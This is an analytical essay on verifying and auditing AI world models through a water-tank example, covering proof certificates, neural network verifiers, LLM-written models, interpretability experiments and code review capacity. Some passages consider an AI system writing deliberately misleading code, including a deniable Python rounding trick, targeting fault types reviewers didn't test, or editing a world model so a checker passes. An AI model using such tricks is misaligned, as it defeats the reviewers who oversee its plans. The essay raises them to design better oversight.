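If the bounds in one row are true, every entry that passes the check in the next row is also true. The row for zero hours is true by definition, so the whole table is true. If an AI system filled in the table and wrote 0.05 instead of 0.08, the checker would calculate 0.08 and reject the entry. If it wrote 0.09, the checker would accept the bound, which is looser than necessary but still true.

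Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, developed this method for Markov decision processes, which are models like the tank's but with a choice of actions in each state. To check a bound that should hold whatever the AI system chooses, the checker repeats the calculation for every available action and compares the table entry with the largest result. If the system can change the pump setting every hour, a table that passes this check gives an upper bound on the overflow probability for any sequence of settings.

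A lower bound, such as a claim that the tank drains with probability at least 0.9, needs more evidence. A state that leads only back to itself would pass a similar check with the value 0.9, because 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, even though the tank never drains from that state. The certificate must therefore also include step counts that show the goal can be reached.

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted certificates because model checkers can be wrong due to programming mistakes, unsound algorithms, rounding errors or faults in third-party libraries. They modified Storm, an established model checker, to produce certificates, and wrote a separate program to check them, which they proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

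A certificate is useful only if checking it takes less work than finding the answer again. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019) gives an example that fails this condition. One can support a claim that a system reaches its goal with at least a given probability by pointing to a smaller part of the system that already does so, but verifying the claim for that part is as hard as verifying the original claim.

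The tank's table needs one entry for each combination of level and hours left. A table for the twenty connected tanks would need about a trillion entries for each hour. Each check would still be simple, but there would be too many, so tools for large models need a shorter description of the bounds.

### The same bound from a neural network

Now suppose the world model is the small network and its input comes from a sensor that can be off by 0.05. The sensor may report level 1 as any number from 0.95 to 1.05, so the engineer can no longer query every possible input. A proof tool shows that for every reading within 0.05 of level 1 or level 2, the network's probability of a rise is between 0.19 and 0.21 and its probability of a fall is between 0.29 and 0.31.

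An overflow is most likely if the rise probability is as high as possible and the fall probability as low as possible. With 0.21 and 0.29, a probability of 0.5 remains for no change. The calculations for the table become:

- level 2, one hour left: 0.21
- level 2, two hours left: 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.315
- level 1, two hours left: 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.0441
- level 1, three hours left: 0.21 × 0.315 + 0.5 × 0.0441 = 0.0882

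The network therefore meets the limit of 0.1, although nobody has read its weights. If the specification allowed only 0.085, the PRISM model would pass, but the proof for the network would fail because these intervals are too wide to rule out a probability above 0.085. The network's actual probability could still be within the limit.

The uncertainty grows with time. Over three hours, the intervals allow an overflow probability between 0.072 and 0.088. If the rise interval also holds at level 0, the range after 24 hours is 0.45 to 0.54, compared with an exact value of 0.497 in the original table.

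### How tools bound a network's outputs

The simplest method passes intervals through the network one layer at a time. It is fast, but it doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose the sensor reading lies between 0.95 and 1.05, two hidden units both copy it, and the output is their difference, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they could vary independently, so it only bounds the difference between −0.1 and 0.1. In a network with many layers, these errors can build up until the bounds are useless.

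A better method tracks each quantity as a linear function of the input. In the example, both units equal the reading, so the tool can subtract one from the other and get exactly 0. Units that aren't linear need an approximation. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. If its input can range from −1 to 1, the tool encloses the bent graph between straight lines. This loses some precision, because at an input of 0 the upper line allows an output of 0.5, while the real output is 0. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, starts at the output and works backwards. Shen and Chou (2026) explain in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that this often gives much tighter bounds than approximating each layer separately from the input onwards.

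If the bounds are still too loose, the tool can split the problem by treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases. In each case the unit is exactly linear. With 30 undecided units there may be about a billion combinations, but in practice the tool can often discard large groups of them early because even the loose bounds are enough to show they are safe.

Constraint solvers instead look for an input that breaks the specification. They write the network as equations, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that could be either active or inactive. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the specification. NeuralSAT, one of the tools in the competition, combines this search with bounds on the network. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records why and skips other combinations that would fail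 for the same reason, a technique taken from logic solvers.

None of these methods can be fast on every network. One set of competition problems consists of logical formulas encoded as networks with a single hidden layer. Verifying such a network requires determining whether the formula can be satisfied, the same problem that makes event probabilities hard to compute in the worst case.

### What current tools can handle

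Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The test networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the tools usually checked much narrower properties on the larger networks.

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs the property covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone with learned dynamics | 275 | Regions of a 6-dimensional state space |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The whole bounded state space, 2 to 6 dimensions |
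| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000–7.4 million | Camera movements of, for example, 0.01 millimetres |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

These are the sizes of the problems the tools attempted, and a tool could run out of time on any of them. In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. The vision transformers and VGGNet-16 were in a separate track for problems that fewer than half of the teams voted to include.

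The row on safety certificates is probably the most informative for a world model, because a bound on harm has to cover every state the system might reach. The problems in that row do cover a whole state space, but their networks have at most a few thousand parameters. The transformers are closer in design to language models, but the organisers had to make them shallow and narrow. They have two or three layers and classify about 60% of small images correctly. A language model with 7 billion parameters has about 50 times as many parameters as even VGGNet-16.

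Verification tools also make mistakes, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer but gives only 10 for a right one. Under its strict scoring, the organisers counted answers from three of the seven tools as incorrect. The number rose to five when they allowed a tolerance of one in a million when checking counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues had found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect answers under either rule. Most of the errors came from SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling and whose "safe" answers aren't presented as proofs.

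The competition doesn't yet require tools to output proofs of their "safe" answers, though the organisers name this as a longer-term goal. For the network version of the tank, a simple checker can confirm the arithmetic that leads to 0.0882, but without a separate proof of the intervals, someone has to trust the tool that produced them.

### Learned dynamics

Much of this research verifies the AI system rather than the world model. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks in which a neural network controls a physical system. Equations describe how the physical system responds, and the network only chooses the control inputs. In the tank example, this would mean verifying a network that controls the pump, with the PRISM model still describing the water.

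Shen and Chou also allow the world model to be a network. Their tool calculates a reachable set, which contains every state the model could reach from an uncertain starting point. It represents the set as a simple polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error, so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. They tested it on drones, on robots that push a T-shaped object (including a real robot), and on systems with up to 72 dimensions. A planner used the sets to choose actions whose possible results stayed within limits.

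The proof tool can also influence how a network is trained. Shen and Chou penalise large reachable sets during training, which makes the finished networks easier to verify. A developer who plans to prove things about a world model can therefore train it with verification in mind, rather than wait to see whether a tool can handle the result.

A reachable set doesn't show how likely its members are. For the tank, the set of levels reachable from level 1 within three hours includes level 3, so this method could only show that an overflow is possible. The method suits specifications such as "the drone never touches the wall". The guarantee also applies to the learned model, with uncertainty of a stated size. If the real object slips in a way the network doesn't predict, it may leave the set the tool certified.

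*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) tries to account for the network's errors by combining reachable sets with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's errors on data it didn't train on to turn its predictions into intervals wide enough to cover, for example, 95% of those errors. The guarantee is probabilistic and depends on future errors resembling past ones. The paper also trains a second network to approximate the intervals' widths, which is another possible source of error.

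### World models written by a language model

A language model can write a world model as a program, which has named variables from the start. Schwoebel and colleagues tested this on three small worlds based on a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a triage queue, each with reference rules they had written by hand. They gave a language model with 7 billion parameters the rules in plain language, and it wrote one program per world. They then compared the programs with the reference rules in eight 20-step runs per world. All 24 runs matched exactly at every step.

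When the same language model predicted each next state directly from the rules, it got none of the 24 runs completely right. Its first mistake came, on average, around step 1.4 in the software world, step 2 in the triage world and step 11 in the orchard. Even a model that is right 95% of the time at each step gets through 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time. A correct program doesn't accumulate errors because it applies the same rules at every step.

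However, the 24 runs tested only three programs, so they are weak evidence of how often a language model writes a correct one. In other trials, all 15 programs from the 7-billion-parameter model passed the system's acceptance tests, and they gave the right next state in 98% of the researchers' test questions. All 15 programs from a 3-billion-parameter model also passed, but they were right on 87% of the questions. A generator this weak can pass the acceptance tests every time without writing one fully correct program.

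Letting the language model try again helped more programs pass the acceptance tests, but a program that passed was hardly more trustworthy. With a single attempt, 62% of the smaller model's programs passed, and those answered 62% of the test questions correctly. With up to four attempts and feedback on what had failed, all of them passed, and they answered 65% correctly. The feedback was still useful because it turned some programs that would have failed into partly correct ones.

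A perfect record on ordinary runs can also mislead. The researchers built a simple predictor that looks up the most similar of 10,000 recorded steps. It completed all eight runs exactly but correctly answered only 30% of the questions designed to exercise every branch of the rules.

The programs also got worse as the worlds became more complicated. With four interacting rules, the 7-billion-parameter model's programs answered every test question correctly. They answered 53% correctly with eight rules and 15% with sixteen. These results come from only three programs for each number of rules, and larger language models would probably do better.

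A larger model helped less when the rules weren't provided. Given 1,000 recorded steps instead of the rules, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs that answered 43% of the questions correctly. A 30-billion-parameter model reproduced about 90% of the recorded steps but answered only 33% of the questions correctly. The recorded actions rarely led to situations where one of the rules makes a visible difference, so the data didn't determine what that rule was.

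Six of the paper's eleven authors work at Quome, a company that hosts the software the paper presents. The paper declares no competing interests. Its claims about exact programs cover only worlds whose state is a record of named quantities, such as counts and prices, and whose rules someone can write down. They exclude worlds that the system has to perceive through images.

### Testing a program and proving something about it

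The acceptance tests cover a limited number of cases. Schwoebel and colleagues' software world is an example of what a proof would add. In that world, shipping a feature increases the team's technical debt and adds a quarter of that debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs. Fixing removes up to two bugs, and refactoring removes up to two units of debt.

A proof that neither number can become negative has to consider only the three actions. Shipping only adds to the two numbers, and the other actions never take a number below 0. If both numbers start at 0 or above, they therefore stay there after any sequence of actions. Testing could not establish this, because a thousand sequences without a failure would not rule out a failure in the next one. The text of the program makes the proof possible, but someone still has to carry it out.

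This proof would still hold if the program added a fifth of the debt instead of a quarter. To prove that the program follows the intended rules, a tool needs those rules in a formal language, but the language model received them in ordinary English. Writing them formally is already much of the work of building the world model.

The difference between testing and proving also matters for probabilities. In another experiment, a program was supposed to add a new arrival to a queue with probability 0.3 at each step. Over 2,000 steps, the accepted programs came within 1.2 percentage points of that figure. The tank network's interval of 0.19 to 0.21 is about as precise, but it covers every sensor reading in the stated range, whereas the 2,000 steps give an estimate for the situations that happened to arise.

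In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes using the proof tool while the world model is being written. A language model would write the world model in a language such as PRISM, a model checker such as Storm would check it against the specification, and the language model would revise the program when the checker found a counterexample. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't test the complete loop. The physicist Max Tegmark hopes instead to obtain verified code from trained networks.

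In a revision loop of this kind, the language model might also remove a counterexample by changing the description of the world instead of the agent's plan, a failure the acceptance tests already illustrate. If a PRISM model of the tank exceeded the overflow limit, lowering the rise probability from 0.2 to 0.1 would make the proof succeed without making the tank safer. The loop therefore needs data from the real environment as well as feedback from the checker. Delgrange's example is a delivery robot that discovers a rarely used shortcut through a warehouse. Its world model predicts that the route is safe because it has no record of the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

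## Checking whether people can read the model

A warehouse worker who read the delivery robot's world model might notice that the forklifts were missing.

The tank can have the same kind of gap. Suppose an old overflow pipe releases water into the street at level 2, but the PRISM model and its specification both put the overflow at level 3. A single rise from level 1 then causes a flood. The true probabilities of an overflow are:

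- level 1, one hour left: 0.2
- level 0, two hours left: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
- level 1, two hours left: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3
- level 1, three hours left: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.362

The certificate still gives 0.08, which is within the 0.1 the specification allows, and it is still a valid proof about the model. A log of hourly levels wouldn't reveal the mistake before the first flood, because until then the water moves exactly as the model predicts. An engineer who remembers the pipe could catch the mistake by reading the condition `level=3`, but an engineer from another plant could follow every calculation and find nothing wrong.

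The task matters as well as the reader and the time available, because it determines which text has to be readable. The overflow level appears in the specification, so the engineer who remembers the pipe could catch this mistake even if the world model were the neural network with 43 unexplained numbers, but she could not catch a wrong rise probability by reading the specification.

### Three things a reader might understand

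"Interpretable" had no agreed technical meaning when Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separated three properties that people had been calling transparency.

A model is **simulatable** if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters to its output in a reasonable time. The tank's table easily meets this standard. Lipton points out that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can be very different. For example, a decision tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on each path can have about a million endpoints. A reader can check any one prediction by answering twenty questions, but she can't check the whole tree, as she would need to for a bound on harm that covers every starting condition.

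**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A model of twenty connected tanks could be decomposable if it had a clear rule for every pipe and pump, even though nobody could work out by hand what the whole system would do. Understanding the parts can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who read a positive weight on its own might conclude that vaccination causes flu.

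**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep learning has no comparable guarantee. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead applies Lipton's term to models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. By that definition, the tank network would arguably qualify if someone published its weights.

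Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules. He accepts that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition narrow the range of disagreement to a few orders of magnitude.

He also describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed that treatment, patients with asthma would have received less of it. A doctor who read the model could see the danger, while a statistician who understood it equally well might accept the pattern as a discovery.

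Researchers have no standard way to measure any of this. The 2026 paper limits the depth of its decision trees, which makes them more likely to be simulatable, but it doesn't test whether readers can simulate them. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey instead. For simulatability, people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. For decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval.

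### Readers who could predict the model and missed its mistakes

A reader who can predict a model's output may still not notice that the output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total, recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. The model had either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants could see its coefficients as well as its predictions. The researchers chose models whose rounded predictions agreed on ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

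In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, each person guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, since its estimates for ordinary apartments were better than theirs.

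The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model.

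| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did visible coefficients make people worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No |
| 4, no warning | About 400 | People no longer had to guess the model's prediction | Yes |
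| 4, with warning | About 400 | A message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms | No |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients overloaded people with information and drew their attention away from the apartment. The results of the third and fourth experiments fit this explanation.

The researchers used the same coefficients to invent the three-bathroom apartment. They could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. Unlike the participants, they were looking for inputs that would make the model fail, which is closer to a safety reviewer's task.

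The participants were laypeople using one simple model in one setting, and plant engineers may do better. But the experiments show that a test of prediction can't replace a test of finding faults. They also suggest, as an easy precaution, having the engineer write down where she thinks the tank overflows before she opens the model.

### CovidSim

CovidSim is a hand-written simulator that few people could read. It simulates how an epidemic spreads among individual people who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London used it for Report 9 of March 2020, which helped persuade the British government to try to suppress Covid-19.

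The simulator has symbolic form, since it is a program with named inputs such as the latent period (the time between catching the disease and becoming infectious). The programmer John Carmack, who helped a little with the code before its release, wrote that it had been a single C file of 15,000 lines, worked on for a decade. The only record found of this is a copy of his posts in a forum thread, *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*. At ten seconds per line, a reader would need about 42 hours to read such a file once. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) quotes Ferguson describing the code as "all in my head, completely undocumented". Hardly anyone except Ferguson may therefore have been able to read the program.

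*Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020) reported that software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess" after it became public. It also reported that Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist, had rerun the simulation and reproduced its results. CODECHECK (2020), a scheme in which reviewers rerun the code behind scientific papers, published his certificate on 29 May. Eglen ran the program, summarised its output with two scripts that Ferguson had supplied, and compared the summaries with Ferguson's values. None of these steps requires understanding any of the program's 15,000 lines. The University of Cambridge, where Eglen works, noted that he had not reviewed the epidemiology in the model.

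According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, the published version gives the same output on Linux, Mac and Windows if users fix the random seeds and the number of threads. Other researchers later used the original version to reproduce the results of Report 9 exactly, but they succeeded only in one cloud environment and failed on a Linux machine.

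The same researchers also examined how much the predictions depend on CovidSim's inputs, of which they counted 940. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 of them, then narrowed the list to the 19 that mattered most and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. The relative spread in predicted deaths was two to three times the relative spread in the inputs. In one scenario, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths, but totals five or six times higher had some probability in the new runs. About half of the variation in that scenario, and two thirds in the other, came from three inputs: the latent period, the delay before infected people isolate, and the effect of social distancing on contacts. A careful reader of the code would have had little chance of working this out without running it.

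Neither scenario matched the deaths that Britain recorded, and in both the epidemic started too slowly. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* found that CovidSim would have forecast well if its users had assumed a higher initial R0, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. Imperial College London presented that work, in *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, as confirmation that its modelling was "robust, reproducible and sound". There is good evidence that the modelling is reproducible, but it is harder to accept that it is robust, because the program can triple the uncertainty in its inputs and the good forecast depended on an R0 that the team had not used.

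Outsiders can do a lot to check a world model without establishing that people can read its code. With CovidSim, they reran the program, varied its inputs and compared its output with the course of the epidemic. Each check produced something useful, and all of them would have worked with the code hidden, as long as the inputs could still be changed.

### Code written to mislead its reader

Ferguson's team had no reason to hide what its program did. But if an AI system writes the world model used to decide whether its own plans go ahead, reviewers have to consider that the code may be designed to mislead them.

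People can write code that looks innocent under inspection but misbehaves. The Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to submit such programs. Entrants in 2015 had to write a program for disarmament inspections that would wrongly confirm the presence of nuclear material. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson showed that invisible control characters can make an editor display source code in a different order from the one the compiler uses, so the reviewer does not see the program that the computer runs.

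A misleading line in the tank model could be much simpler. Suppose the sensor reports the water level in half steps, and the modeller intends to treat any reading of 2.5 or more as level 3. The program converts the reading with one line:

```
level = round(reading)
```

Many people learned at school that halves round up, but Python rounds a half to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2 and the model records no overflow. An engineer who tests the line with 1.5 gets 2, as she expected. A programmer could easily make this mistake by accident, so one who made it deliberately could plausibly deny it.

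If someone has stated the intended conversion formally, a proof tool that follows Python's exact rules will find that 2.5 gives the wrong level, even if the line looks right to a reader. It can't detect a false statement about the plant, such as the wrong overflow level.

### More code than people can review

Readable code also gives no protection if nobody has time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (accepted changes to the code). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

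The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
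| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. A silent approval may follow careful reading, and the data can't show how often it does. But the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reading each one carefully would have taken longer.

The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. They don't conclude that the lost human review had contributed little, or that the automated reviewers made up for it, because reversals miss many defects and incidents. A company reverses a change when someone notices a problem, and nobody would notice the wrong overflow level in the tank model until the street flooded.

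The researchers studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and did not test how many faults its reviewers could find. Even so, a developer who says people will audit an AI-written world model should be able to say how many hours the auditors have and how much new code they will receive each week.

### Reading an explanation instead of the code

A reviewer who is short of time may read a summary of the model. This works only if the summary is correct, and an AI system that writes an accurate program may still summarize it poorly.

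In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) scored the law an AI agent proposed separately from its explanation. They built 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as forces that change over time or invisible particles that attract visible ones. The agent placed test particles in a world, observed their paths over several rounds, and then submitted a law written in Python and an explanation in words. The researchers scored the law by how well it predicted the paths of new particles. Another language model scored the explanation against a list of points written by human experts.

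Eleven language models each made five attempts at every world. An attempt passed if the law's error was below 10% of the natural variation in the paths and the explanation scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

| Model | Prediction error (share of the variation) | Mean explanation score | Worlds passed on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.002 | 0.59 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 26.4% |
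| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.1 | 0.33 | 4.5% |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest explanation score. Their explanation scores differ by less than the margins of error, so this comparison is only weak evidence that a model can predict better without explaining better. The effect of extra experiments is more informative, because after the fourth round GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving while its explanations did not improve significantly. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to settle on a law early and adjust its parameters without reconsidering the physics. A flexible formula can fit the paths closely while having the wrong structure.

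The explanation scores come from a single language model, and the worlds are small. The benchmark also compares each explanation with the true physics, whereas a reviewer needs to know whether the explanation matches the submitted code. A reviewer who reads only the explanation can't tell whether it is correct about the world while the code does something else, or faithfully describes code that is wrong.

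### Counting planted faults

A developer can test readability directly by putting known faults into copies of the model and counting how many the readers find.

1. Choose readers with the same background as the people who will do the real review, and give them the same documents and the same amount of time.
2. Have someone else plant the faults and keep a record of them. Leave some copies unaltered, and don't tell the readers how many faults to expect.
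3. Include each kind of fault that could invalidate the safety claim, such as a wrong number, a missing rule, a misleading line of code or a false statement about the plant.
4. Count the faults found and the correct lines that readers reported as faulty. A reader who marks every line as suspicious finds every fault but has shown no understanding.

If the engineer finds all 20 planted faults, the result gives only an upper bound on her miss rate, as with simulated runs that show no harm. If she misses faults independently of one another, the 95% upper bound is 13.9%, because (1 − 0.139)<sup>20</sup> is about 0.05.

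| Faults planted | Faults missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 21.6% |
| 59 | 0 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

With a miss rate of 13.9%, she has a 53% chance of missing at least one fault if the real model contains five such faults. A second reader would help, but probably less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests, because people tend to overlook the same difficult faults.

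The count also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If a reader finds 16 of 20 planted faults and eight real ones, she seems to find about 80% of faults. The model then probably had about ten real faults, and she missed about two. This estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

That assumption often fails. If the tester changes 20 probabilities in the tank's table without adjusting the others in the same row, the engineer can find every fault by checking that each row adds up to 1. We couldn't tell from her perfect score whether she would notice the wrong overflow level. To test for that, the tester has to learn facts about the plant and alter the model to contradict them, for example by swapping the capacities of two pumps or moving the overflow from level 3 to level 2. An author who wants to deceive the reviewers can look for a kind of fault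 the test left out. The tester also can't contradict a fact they don't know, so if everyone has forgotten the old pipe, the test can't measure whether a reader would miss it.

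## Matching each safety claim to the meaning it needs

An engineer who finds every fault planted in the tank model has shown that she can read the model, but her result is little evidence that the tank overflows with probability at most 0.1. A developer who offers it as evidence for that bound has switched from one meaning of "explicit" to another partway through the argument. Reviewers can catch such switches by checking which meaning the argument for each safety claim depends on.

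### The removal method

1. Write the claim as a full sentence that names the event, the period, the starting conditions and the confidence required. "The model is explicit, so the system is safe" is too vague to test.
2. List the premises of the argument for the claim.
3. Take away one meaning of "explicit" and think of a model that still has the other two.
4. Go through the premises again with that model. If they all hold, the argument doesn't need the missing meaning. If one fails, the argument was relying on it.

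For step 3, these models will usually do:

| Meaning removed | A model that keeps the other two |
|---|---|
| Tractable probability | A short simulator with published code and too many random inputs to sum over |
| Symbolic form | An operator's handbook in plain English that gives a probability for every situation but never defines terms such as "heavy rain" |
| Human readability | The long obscure program |

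When either of two meanings would be enough for a safety argument, removing one at a time can make both look unnecessary. It therefore helps to also test the argument on a model that is explicit in none of the three senses, such as the sealed sampler. A failed argument doesn't refute the claim, because another argument may support it better.

### "In the model, harm has probability at most p"

This argument needs an upper bound on an event probability and nothing else from the model. Even the sealed sampler can supply one, provided the claim allows for a confidence level. An inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959 gives a sufficient number of runs:

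k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>),

where ε is the error we will accept and δ is the probability of a larger one. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, k is about 18,400. If 8% of those runs end in an overflow, the upper bound is 0.09. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which needs only about half as many runs here.

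They also found that many simulation tools calculate intervals that are wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. The textbook formula estimates the error from the variation among the runs. If none of 1,000 runs ends in an overflow, there is no variation, and the formula gives an upper bound of exactly zero, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound is about 0.0037. Another mistake is to keep adding runs until the interval looks narrow enough, since the runs that narrow it may also make it wrong.

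If the claim can't be qualified by a confidence level, sampling isn't enough, and the developer needs an exact calculation or a proof. Tractable probability and symbolic form can both help with this, but readability doesn't affect the bound.

### "The evidence favours this theory over its rivals"

To compare two theories, we need the probability that each gave to the data. A theory with adjustable parameters gives a different probability for each setting, so we average over the settings, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand. Statisticians call the ratio of two such averages the Bayes factor. Because only the ratio matters, we don't need to know a factor common to all the theories. If the engineer with the ten-hour log had recorded only that the water rose in three of the hours, but not which ones, both of her probabilities would have been 120 times as large and the posterior weights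 would have been the same.

Without tractable probabilities, the developer has only simulators. She can use approximate Bayesian computation, which favours the theory whose simulations match the real data more often. In practice she compares summaries of the data, which can omit relevant evidence. Suppose rises are independent in one theory and come in bursts in the other. If she only counts the rises, she loses the pattern that distinguishes the two theories.

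Robert, Marin and Pillai (2011) argue in *Why approximate Bayesian computational (ABC) methods cannot handle model choice problems* that, in general, no amount of computation can guarantee that ABC gives correct posterior probabilities for rival models. *Metropolis-Hastings via Classification* (2021) gives an example in which the true Bayes factor between two models is 9, but the estimate from a simple summary of the data approaches 1, as if the data favoured neither model.

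A neural network can estimate the ratio without summaries. *Deep Bayes Factors* (2023) trains a classifier on simulated data from both theories and obtains the Bayes factor from its output. The claim therefore doesn't strictly require computing either density, but the classifier was trained only on simulated data, and the real data may differ.

Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested what happens then in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*. They compared two models of whether two groups of measurements have the same average. All four of their methods were fairly accurate on data that one of the models could have produced. When the researchers moved the groups apart by three standard deviations in each direction, the classifier and a network trained to estimate the probability of the data directly no longer estimated the Bayes factor accurately.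 Methods that first estimated each model's parameters did far better, especially after extra training on shifted data. Across the paper's four case studies, that extra training helped reliably only where the researchers could compute the likelihood.

The weakness matters because anyone comparing rival theories expects some of them to be wrong, and a wrong theory may never simulate anything like the real data. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on software for this kind of inference, the network's posterior may then not match any coherent Bayesian update. A developer without a likelihood therefore needs separate evidence that the estimate works on data like the real data. Symbolic form can make the likelihood easier to calculate, but readability doesn't affect the weights.

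### "The proof covers every case in the model"

"Every case" is a definite set only if the model's rules define what happens in each one. The handbook doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody can prove anything about all hours of heavy rain without knowing which hours count. The obscure program does, and so does a model without probabilities, since a proof that a drone never touches a wall doesn't use them. This claim needs only one half of symbolic form, the defined mathematical meaning, so the unnamed quantities inside a neural network don't rule it out.

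An example in Worden's *AI and World Models* (2026) shows why readability can't replace the proof. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Anyone can read an entry such as 17 × 23 = 391, and the program passes 120 tests. We still have no reason to trust the next answer, because nothing connects one entry to another. Worden concludes that nobody could prove a useful general property of such a device. This is true if the table is too large to go through or if nobody can open it. Otherwise, a program could prove the table correct by comparing every entry with the correct product.

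A file may also have a less exact meaning than its users assume. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that the standard formats for neural networks and their specifications had no formal definition. The documentation for convolution, a common operation, describes it in one sentence with no mathematics. Verifiers may also treat a network's numbers as exact when the deployed program rounds them. A proof covers every case in the deployed model only if someone has shown that the verifier and the deployed program interpret the file the same way.

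### "The specification refers to what people care about"

A specification that forbids flooding needs a variable for flooding, and the camera network has none, only 512 unlabelled numbers. Even if a model has a variable called `flood`, that variable may not track floods.

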